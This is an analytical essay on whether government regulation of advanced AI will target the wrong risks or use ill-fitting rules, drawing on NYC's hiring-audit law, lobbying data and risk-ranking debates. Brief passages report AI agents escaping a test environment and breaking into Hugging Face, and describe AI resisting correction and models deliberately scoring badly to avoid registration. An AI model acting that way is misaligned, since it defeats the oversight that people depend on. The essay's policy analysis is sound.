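# Will governments' responses to advanced AI be misdirected?

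## What the prediction says and how to test it

A common prediction is that governments will act on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but that their responses will often be misdirected. A response has the wrong target if the government addresses a lesser risk while neglecting a greater one, and the wrong instrument if the government picks a serious risk but writes a rule that barely reduces it or makes it worse.

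*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 essay by the blogger 1a3orn, calls misdirection almost certain. It gives a fictional example of regulation aimed at the wrong target. A regulator delays a new model because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, and a safety researcher has to fix that instead of studying capabilities she thinks are dangerous. Real examples are harder to agree on because people disagree about which risks are greatest.

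New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, is a plausible example of the wrong instrument. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such software unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers some months later and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

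The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, weighs it above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether that is so. A firm with no posted audit may therefore use no such tool, or may use one and have judged itself exempt. Nearly all the posted audits showed the less-favoured group selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most-favoured group, a common threshold for fairness. This could be because the tools were fair or because firms with bad results kept them private. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it.

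This is partly the fault of the law's text, which gave the city no power to investigate without a complaint, and partly the result of poor administration. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and cited badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. A better-run department might achieve more with the same law, so the case that the law was the "wrong instrument" is good but not conclusive.

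### Three claims that sound similar

The prediction concerns where governments aim. People often hear it as a prediction about how much they will do.

The prediction is that governments will misdirect their responses to advanced AI, not that they will ignore it. Neglect already looked unlikely in November 2023, when *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described the demand for regulation as at "near fever pitch". By then, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren had proposed a commission with power to license large technology platforms, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences, registration and audits for advanced models. Proposals are easier to make than laws are to pass, but these show that legislators were paying attention to AI.

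The prediction also differs from the claim that governments will regulate too little. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made that kind of claim about banking when he argued that lax supervision was a major cause of the 2008 financial crisis and that regulation should have been much tighter. Someone who thinks this about AI wants more of roughly what governments are doing, and would expect doubling the regulator's budget to help. Someone who expects misdirection doubts that it would, because most of the extra money would fund the wrong measures.

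The prediction that governments' responses will be misdirected also differs from the claim that they will regulate too much. The computer scientist Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, objects to limits on which systems people may develop and who may develop them. This objection is about freedom, so it would apply even if every rule worked as its drafters hoped. A government's response can be misdirected whether its rules are light or heavy, and a government can do too much about one risk and too little about another at the same time.

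### Regulatory mismatch and value conflict

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that regulation has the same structure as the "alignment problem" in AI safety, the worry that a system will pursue the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant. A regulator writes down an objective to protect something society values, and firms change their behaviour in response. Some of what society values can be lost at either step.

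Regulatory mismatch is a poor fit between a rule and the harm it is meant to reduce. Guha and colleagues also call it vertical misalignment, because they draw value, objective and behaviour as a column and the mismatch is between levels of that column. Their clearest example is differential privacy, a method that adds statistical noise to data so that published results reveal little about any one person. The strength of the protection depends mainly on a numerical setting called epsilon, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1 and about 22,000 when epsilon is 10. A law that required differential privacy but let firms choose the setting would allow a firm to comply fully while protecting almost nobody.

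A more contested example concerns biological weapons. A government might restrict large, openly available language models for fear that they will help someone build a pathogen. Guha and colleagues reply that an attacker could turn to smaller or proprietary models, and that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots of 2023. They also ask whether, in a few years, open models will outnumber the laboratories able to make pathogens and the suppliers of the raw materials. If so, controls on laboratories and suppliers may work better. Unlike the differential privacy example, this argument depends on an estimate of how much the models add to what an attacker could already do, and that estimate has to be redone as models improve.

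Value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, is a clash between the goals that rules are meant to serve. For example, an auditor generally needs to know people's race to check whether an algorithm treats racial groups equally, but privacy rules require organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. American federal agencies faced this conflict when an executive order required them to assess racial disparities while the Privacy Act of 1974 limited the data they could hold. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported data problems that impeded the assessments.

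Mismatch is roughly the same as choosing the wrong instrument. Value conflict is weaker evidence of misdirection, because a rule that protects privacy but hinders bias testing may be a sensible trade-off. It is misdirected only if the value it sacrifices matters more than privacy. Neither concept settles whether the regulator chose the right harm to address. Guha and colleagues leave that question open and describe the relative importance of harms as "fiercely contested".

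### Whose ranking of risks?

Before calling a target wrong, a person has to say whose list of risks they are using. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds of harm that people cite when they call for AI regulation, and there is no common unit for ranking them. The harms include buggy code, biased bail decisions, lost jobs, carbon emissions and a pandemic designed with AI's help.

Whether Local Law 144 was misdirected depends on which risk worries you most. If it is discrimination, the city chose a good target but a weak instrument. Someone more worried about catastrophic risk (mass casualties, or humans losing control of AI systems) would see hiring software as a minor matter, which even a flawless audit law would not change. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay critical of proposals to license AI models, quotes experts who make the opposite complaint, that attention to existential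 risk "takes the air out of more pressing issues".

People who share a top priority can still disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. A commenter on the essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* contrasts people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% with people who put it above 80%. Both groups want above all to avoid catastrophe. But the commenter thinks rules strict enough to satisfy the second group carry a significant chance of causing one, through totalitarian government or through officials who handle the technology worse than companies would. That risk may be worth taking if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 80%, but it may well not be at 10%.

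The simplest test is whether a policy achieves the government's stated aim, which requires no ranking of risks. If a city says it wants less discrimination in hiring, one can check whether discrimination has fallen. This test can detect a wrong instrument but not a wrong target. To test for a wrong target, a critic has to publish a ranking of risks before looking at the rules. Otherwise the critic could rank whatever risk the government picked as the lesser one. Waiting to see which harms occur may not work for catastrophic risks, because they may leave no record until it is too late to use it.

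Neglect also has to be shown separately, because governments do many things at once. A city's hiring law is evidence that catastrophic risk was neglected only if the law used up staff, money or political attention that would otherwise have gone to that risk. A city consumer department was probably never going to regulate the most capable AI models.

### Compared with what?

Whether a rule counts as misdirected also depends on the comparison, which could be an ideal rule, no rule, or the rule that would probably have passed instead.

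An ideal hiring law would presumably let inspectors investigate on their own initiative, put all the audits in one public register and place duties on the companies that build the software. Local Law 144 looks weak by comparison, but New York City could not have enacted all of that ideal, because it has authority over employers within its borders and none over software developers based elsewhere. Compared with no law at all, Local Law 144 produced a handful of public audits and a small market for auditors, at some cost to employers and perhaps with some false reassurance to applicants. The third comparison, with other laws that could have passed, matters most to a legislator about to vote, but it is the hardest to make because it requires a guess about politics. Guha and colleagues largely set political feasibility aside, and they acknowledge that a flawed design may be the useful part of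 a scheme that could pass.

Judging a real arrangement against a perfect one is an error known as the nirvana fallacy. The economist Harold Demsetz described it in 1969, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces. In what he called the nirvana approach, an analyst finds a gap between the ideal and the real and concludes that the real is inefficient. Demsetz contrasted this with the comparative institution approach, which asks which of the available arrangements would cope best.

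Demsetz criticised economists who found a flaw in markets and prescribed government as though government had none. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) makes the same criticism of AI policy. He argues that proposals for licences and audits focus on AI companies' profit motive and overlook the state's limited expertise and slow reactions. He also criticises a provision in China's 2023 measures on generative AI for setting a standard close to zero risk while ignoring that this leads chatbots to refuse to answer.

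The nirvana fallacy applies equally to people who idealize markets. In *The Nirvana Fallacy Revisited*, Posner (2011) recalls learning the phrase in Chicago as a rebuke to people who believed in costless government, then watching conservatives come to treat markets as the nirvana, with finance as the result. *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole, 2013) finds a similar error in Demsetz's own work. Two years before he attacked the nirvana approach, Demsetz argued for private over common property by examining the cost of making common ownership work, but not the cost of converting to private ownership. Zhang arguably does something similar when he writes that AI companies under "sufficient market forces" will keep reducing the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The two sides disagree mostly about whether those forces are sufficient, particularly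 for harms to people who are not customers.

A passage from a 2023 scholarly volume, reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026), argues that measuring either markets or politics against an unachievable ideal helps nobody. One can accept this and still start with a presumption against government action. The economist Gary Becker, replying to Posner, proposed favouring such action only where market failures are "quite large and persistent", and he counted massive pollution among them. Catastrophic risk from AI, if it is real, would seem to qualify, so the argument again depends on how the risks are ranked.

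### How strong is the claim?

Writers who predict misdirection do not all predict the same amount of it, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

The weakest version of the prediction is that some responses will be misdirected. Only a long run of AI rules without a serious misfire would count against it, and Local Law 144 is probably one such misfire already. But this version is true of nearly every field of policy. The economist Ronald Coase, whom Cole quotes, thought that people are always choosing between arrangements that are "all more or less failures". Arguing that governments should not regulate because some rules will misfire commits the nirvana fallacy.

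A bolder version holds that most responses will be misdirected. Testing it would require listing every binding AI rule in force in certain jurisdictions on a certain date before scoring any of them, so that the sample isn't just the rules that critics or admirers remember. If more than half addressed a risk high on the published ranking and measurably reduced it, the claim would be false. Some rules, like New York's, yield too little information to score, and dropping them or counting them as failures could change the result. Someone would also have to decide whether a minor disclosure statute counts for as much as a law on the most capable models. The version in the Stanford HAI brief is easier to check because it is conditional. It holds that misalignment is "almost assured" while governments lack good information about harms and risks. If governments obtained that information, for instance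 through compulsory incident reports, and their rules matched the harms and risks no better, the diagnosis would be wrong.

The strongest version of the prediction is that governments' responses, taken together, will be worse than doing nothing. This could be false even if most rules are misdirected. If nine out of ten rules each do one unit of harm and the tenth prevents twenty, the public is still eleven units better off. This version could also be true when nearly all the rules are well aimed, because one rule that does twenty units of harm would outweigh nine that each do one unit of good. Testing it therefore requires estimating the size of the largest effects, not just counting how many rules are misdirected.

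*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* states the strongest version of the prediction in its title. It forecasts that companies will present new and more dangerous models as minor updates of old ones to avoid costly re-certification, as the writer says happened with Boeing's 737 MAX 8. But the writer grants that in fields overseen by agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, where governments also do "pretty poorly", a free-for-all would likely be worse. So even on the writer's view, governments' poor performance is not enough to show that AI regulation will probably make the world less safe, and the argument has to rest on something particular to AI.

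The strongest version of the prediction would be less plausible if places with AI rules had fewer serious incidents than similar places without them, or if a developer found a dangerous fault only because a rule forced it to look. Evidence that developers had relabelled models to avoid testing, or had moved safety staff from serious hazards to paperwork, would support it. For catastrophic risk, the number of incidents may stay at zero with or without rules, so a test would have to rely mostly on the other, indirect signs.

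## Why governments might target the wrong risks

The argument that governments will target the wrong AI risks usually has two premises: officials act on a risk when voters can see it or an organised group presses them about it, and the most important AI risks meet neither condition. If both are true, most official effort will go to lesser risks.

Both premises are too strong. Officials sometimes take up a problem because a scientific adviser or an intelligence service worries about it, so the first premise holds only as a tendency, and so does the conclusion. The second premise assumes we know which AI risks matter most, but experts disagree about that.

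### What voters notice

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated hazards on a range of qualities. These qualities formed two main clusters. One, which he called dread, covers hazards that people feel they cannot control, that could kill many at once, and whose harms fall unfairly. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 17th, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

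An official who follows the public's ranking will therefore worry more about reactors than about X-rays, which is the wrong priority if only expected deaths matter. Slovic was more sympathetic to the public because he thought people were also weighing things like fairness, which a count of deaths leaves out.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how such fears spread. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example. When a few people publicise a case, others who know little about it take the publicity as evidence and repeat it, which makes the case easier to recall and the risk seem even more likely. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous, and politicians respond to what looks like a consensus. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood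 in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. Alarm there helped produce the federal Superfund law of 1980, though Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to residents was weak. A cascade can also start from a real danger, so a fear that spread this way is not necessarily mistaken.

For AI, dread and availability can draw attention to different risks. An AI system that escapes human control has nearly every quality on Slovic's dread list, and it is also new and hard to observe. People who hear about it are likely to want strict rules against it, which would lead officials to focus on catastrophic risk. But until recently there was no example to recall, and availability favours harms that have already happened, such as a deepfake of a candidate or a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm.

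In 2024, availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, seemed to be the stronger influence on Americans' views of AI risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a survey of 4,800 Americans in June 2024. Respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential harm, and they thought immediate harms were more likely. They expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. The respondents came from an online panel, so their exact ratings may not match those of the whole country, but the gap in perceived capability and likelihood was clear.

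In a March 2026 Pew survey, about a third of Americans said data centres do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life (Fortune, 2026). People notice a data centre because it is nearby and may raise their electricity bill. The finding fits the first premise, but it does not show whether dread of catastrophe has grown.

A vivid example of losing control of AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI's software agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies. In an opinion piece that autumn, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, complained that Anthropic's chief executive,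 Dario Amodei, had "transfixed Washington" with warnings that his products could end humanity. Polls from 2024 can't show how voters reacted to any of this, but by late 2026 it was hard to argue that officials in Washington were unaware of the risk of losing control of AI.

The second premise is better supported in the American states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks mentioned in the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one with those in a large catalogue of research papers. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the papers and in none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the papers and in 16% of the reports according to the study's table, or 13% according to its text. Half of the reports mentioned AI that works worse for some groups than for others, compared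 with 17% of the papers.

Some of this has innocent explanations. The papers set out to classify AI risks, so they naturally mention more of them. States have no armies or spy agencies, and many of the committees had been asked how AI could help state government and the local economy. But the reports also said little about several present harms. Environmental damage appeared in 16% of the reports and 38% of the papers, and the concentration of power in 16% and 41%. Across the sectors they covered, the reports went into more depth about AI's benefits than its risks. So the reports left out catastrophic risk, but not simply because they were covering everyday harms in full.

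### Who organises

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups in which each member has little at stake. Suppose a rule would bring five firms $60 million each and cost 300 million people $1 each. The total gain equals the total loss, but each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while a citizen who spends an afternoon fighting the rule can save only a dollar, and would save it anyway if someone else defeated the rule.

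George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Capture doesn't require bribery. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a short online explainer, points out that agencies tend to recruit from the industries they oversee because people there have the technical expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because lawmakers who know little about it seek help from the companies with the most expertise.

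Catastrophic risk has an effective lobby, although on Olson's reasoning it should have hardly any, because its victims would be everybody, including people not yet born. Researchers who work on present harms complain, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), that people worried about extinction are better organised, better at getting sympathisers into influential positions, and better at framing how governments respond. Some of those people dispute that they have more resources. But a few donors who care a great deal about a risk can clearly pay for advocacy that millions of slightly affected citizens would not. Olson's theory may fit some present harms better, since job applicants who never learn that software rejected them are unlikely to organise.

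Like AI companies, other groups with money at stake could influence which risks governments address. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten the income of lawyers, schools, health-care providers and media companies, which already have political experience. A campaign to keep AI out of legal advice could take up a legislature's time even if bad legal advice is not among AI's worst risks.

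The most detailed study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI. They count something as capture only if industry influence caused a policy that goes against the public interest. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, and influence over academics in 10.

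Agenda-setting matters most for which risks governments target. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the heavy focus on AI that generates text and images allows the use of AI in policing, the military and surveillance to be ignored. Others said companies had told officials that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or had presented their own voluntary practices as the natural model for the law.

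Most of the experts interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas the airlines Stigler described wanted strict rules that kept rivals out. Only three experts discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Some experts cited attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act, for example by raising its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model faces extra duties. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

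Companies have spent far more since then. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, a record. Much of that came from large, established companies. Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

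The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their spending is rising quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $3.17 million for the second quarter, and the filings that Infobae cites add up to $3.64 million for the third. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $2.15 million in the third quarter.

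Campaign spending is much larger. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, says the industry put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figure does not separate AI from the companies' other concerns.

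The subjects the companies listed give a better idea than these sums of which risks they wanted officials to look at. According to Infobae, OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for rivals that share information. Anthropic's list included export controls, children's online safety and who pays for data centres' electricity. So companies do raise the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) with officials. The second premise is wrong if it means that no organised group talks to the government about these risks. A weaker version could still be right if the companies raise them mainly to keep the rules light.

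### Why company influence may not mean a wrong target

AI companies often want different policies. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In June of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also warned against treating the industry as a single actor. Disagreement among companies gives officials several sources of advice, but it doesn't help much with a risk that every company would prefer to play down.

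Companies also lose policy fights. Congress rejected the moratorium, as Migineishvili and colleagues note. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the rise in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. If that is right, the companies may have lobbied heavily partly because they were worried about losing.

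A company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. A firm might back a weapons test because it thinks the test is needed, because it already runs one and wants its rivals to bear the same cost, or both. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match one group's wishes without being evidence enough of regulatory capture. To establish capture, a critic has to show that a different rule would have been better for the public and that industry pressure prevented it.

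When companies support regulation, the details of what they propose still need checking. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an October 2026 Los Angeles Times column, recalls that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The columnist thinks he preferred that agency because it was short of money and the alternative regulator was aggressive. The column raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's proposal to make a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the main US overseer of AI, because nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards.

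Tran and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, extracting the evidence each comment cited. Business comments cited less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is decent evidence against one theory of capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The study does not cover private meetings, which most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought important and which rarely leave a public record.

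There is good evidence that companies help set the agenda, but much weaker evidence that they have pulled it away from the most important risks. Testing the second claim requires an agreed ranking of risks, and when Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different answers.

### Three ways to rank the risks

People who prioritize catastrophic risk point to the scale of the harm and the difficulty of recovering from it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two main routes to such a catastrophe. In one, someone uses AI to help make a weapon such as an engineered pathogen. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. Either might happen only once, so a government could not wait to learn from a first case.

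This ranking depends heavily on probability. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people. Someone who gives it a 1% chance will count 100,000 expected deaths and will probably rank it above almost anything else on a legislature's list, while someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance will count ten expected deaths.

People who put present harms first think that AI is already hurting people and that the government knows enough to act. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a response to a statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They suspect that most of the signatories think runaway AI is some way off and would require an unpredictable scientific advance. If so, harms that have already begun are more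 urgent. They add that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to be done sooner by a malicious or reckless person using AI. They also argue that if a country fails to deal with today's risks, there is little reason to be confident that it will deal with future ones.

The claim about timing was a judgement made in May 2023, and the July 2026 break-in makes it harder to hold as confidently. The other two claims do not depend on the one about timing. The point about reckless people can even support some catastrophic-risk policies, such as controls on weapons research.

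People in this camp disagree about which present harms to put first. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers and researchers overlook addiction to AI products and the loss of skills from relying on them. Neither features much in older lists of present harms, which concentrate on bias, privacy and misinformation.

A third group expects AI to cause mostly familiar kinds of harm and wants to handle them with familiar kinds of policy. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, and Sayash Kapoor develop this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they favor resilience (society's ability to withstand misuse) over restrictions on models. Khan shares part of this view. She wants officials to begin with laws already in force, such as product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and points out that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies proceed. But she also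 wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems and breaking up the largest AI companies.

Bristow and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the first two groups to different estimates of how probable uncontrollable AI systems are, and to a moral difference. People worried about extinction tend to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while people worried about present harms tend to give extra weight to those who are already badly off. Better evidence could bring the estimates closer together but might not change the moral disagreement. Bristow and colleagues also stress that many people fit neither camp, and that the two camps support many of the same policies.

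### The same three laws under each ranking

A government might consider three laws on AI. The first would require developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The second would ban hiring systems that discriminate by race or sex. The third would limit companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner, for example by restricting children's use of them.

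| Law | Catastrophic risk first | Present harms first | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons test before release | The most important of the three | Less urgent than harms already happening | Controls on laboratories and suppliers may do more |
| Ban on biased hiring systems | Worthwhile, but a lesser risk | A high priority | Enforce existing discrimination law first |
| Limit on companion chatbots | Worthwhile, but a lesser risk | A high priority, especially for those worried about addiction | Try product liability and consumer law first |

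Suppose a legislature passes only the hiring ban. Someone who puts catastrophic risk first will call this misdirected and ask for a weapons test. Someone who prefers ordinary policy may also call it misdirected, but would ask for more investigators to enforce the existing discrimination law. Someone who puts present harms first might be fairly satisfied. If the legislature had passed only the weapons test, the first person might be fairly satisfied, while the third would call it misdirected and ask for the hiring ban.

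A legislator would learn very little about what to do next from a survey in which most experts agreed that AI policy was misdirected, because half of those experts might want to undo what the other half wanted to strengthen. The survey would be useful only if the experts also said how they would change the policy.

Some of the disagreement in the table is about which policies to use. A person could rank engineered pandemics first and still prefer the controls on laboratories and suppliers that Guha and colleagues discuss. Evidence could settle disagreements about policies more easily than whether discrimination in hiring matters more than a small chance of a pandemic.

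If the legislature passes all three laws, the criticism that it chose the wrong target mostly fails. Critics could still object that one law was too weak or another too expensive. But nobody would have to give up the law they cared about most, unless passing one made the others harder to pass or enforce.

### Does attention to one risk take it from another?

Many people who put present harms first believe that governments do target the wrong risks. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial and replies to it.

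Hoes and Gilardi tested whether news about AI as an existential threat makes people worry less about its immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five news items about the existential threat. Others saw items about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential items made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms.

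The detailed results were less consistent. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they reduced how serious people thought those harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. That drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. A strong distraction effect would probably have shown up more than once. But reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and committees, which have limited time for hearings, may find it harder than individuals to attend to two risks at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open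 what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument as it applies to politics. They take it to claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives over public debate, a corporate focus on future risks, and legislation aimed at those risks. They find little evidence that the talk caused any of these. For example, ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes.

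A few prominent laws are a small sample. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The authors accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data might reduce present harms, but some people worried about existential risk would expect it to achieve nothing. A regulator with one team of engineers would have to decide how much of the team's time to spend on it.

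The state committee reports suggest that warnings about extinction have not crowded out present harms in official work. All but one of the 18 reports came from committees working in 2023 or later, when those warnings were prominent in the news. Yet 61% of the reports discussed unfair discrimination, almost the same share as in the research papers (63%), and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals.

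The same numbers don't show that attention to present harms crowded out attention to catastrophic risks, either. A committee that never considered the risk of losing control of AI might have ignored it even with twice the staff and no other risks to discuss. To show crowding out in either direction, a researcher would need to follow a body with a fixed budget, such as a legislative committee or a regulator's technical team, and see whether its work on one kind of risk fell when its work on the other rose.

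## Why the available policy instruments might fit badly

A government that has chosen a serious AI risk to address still needs a rule that reduces it. Guha and colleagues examine four often-proposed kinds of AI rule: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They distinguish technical feasibility (whether anyone knows how to do what a rule requires) from institutional feasibility (whether the government has the staff, knowledge and powers to run it).

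A rule can be technically feasible but poorly enforced. Nutrition labels are technically feasible because chemists know how to measure the fat in a biscuit. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped randomly sampling foods decades ago, and a federal watchdog concluded in 1994 that the labels' accuracy would depend largely on the food industry.

The article came out in December 2024, and some of its doubts have held up better than others.

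### Disclosure

A disclosure law makes an organisation publish information about AI. A police force might have to list the systems it uses, a developer might have to report how well a model performs, and a bank might have to explain why its software refused a particular loan.

Explanations are the hardest of these to produce. Guha and colleagues report little agreement among researchers on how to explain a large model's output or measure the quality of an explanation. That doubt remains, and Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that there is no scientific understanding of how or why these models work. A law requiring explanations might push developers towards simpler models that are easier to explain but make more mistakes.

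Companies do most of the work of disclosure, which makes it look cheap to run, but someone has to check what they publish. In 2020, a presidential order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. At most half of the agencies known to have used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial scanning and added it only after academic researchers pointed out the omission. A government that has trouble listing its own AI uses will probably also have trouble checking disclosures from thousands of companies.

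One fix is to ask for test results instead of details about how a model was built. Meta trained a language model on a carefully chosen collection of scientific papers, and it still produced false scientific claims. A buyer who knew only what data Meta had used might have expected the model to be more accurate.

Another remedy is to collect reports of AI failures, as the FDA does for problems with medicines. Guha and colleagues favour this because so little is known about how often AI causes harm. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. But it works best for failures that people notice, so a car crash is much more likely to be reported than an unfair rejection by hiring software.

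### Registration

Registration sends information to the government instead of the public, and most proposals would ban unregistered models. The regulator therefore needs a way to decide which models must be registered.

Danger is the obvious criterion for deciding which models must be registered, but researchers have no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. A model's abilities can also change after its release, because users can train it further or connect it to other software. Scores on standard tests are easy to measure but easy to distort. A model may do well because its training data included the questions, and a developer who wants to avoid registering could deliberately make its model score badly.

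Enforcement is a separate problem. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules. Sponsors could face penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to punish anyone.

Guha and colleagues also worried that registrations would swamp the regulator, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models. This is a good objection to registering AI in general, but a poor one to registering only frontier models, because few companies build them.

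Hadfield proposed a register of that kind in 2023 with two colleagues, one of whom, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues. They suggested setting the initial threshold just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They meant the threshold to mark the point beyond which the government does not know what companies are building. They did not claim that danger begins there, so it would not matter much if the threshold tracked risk badly.

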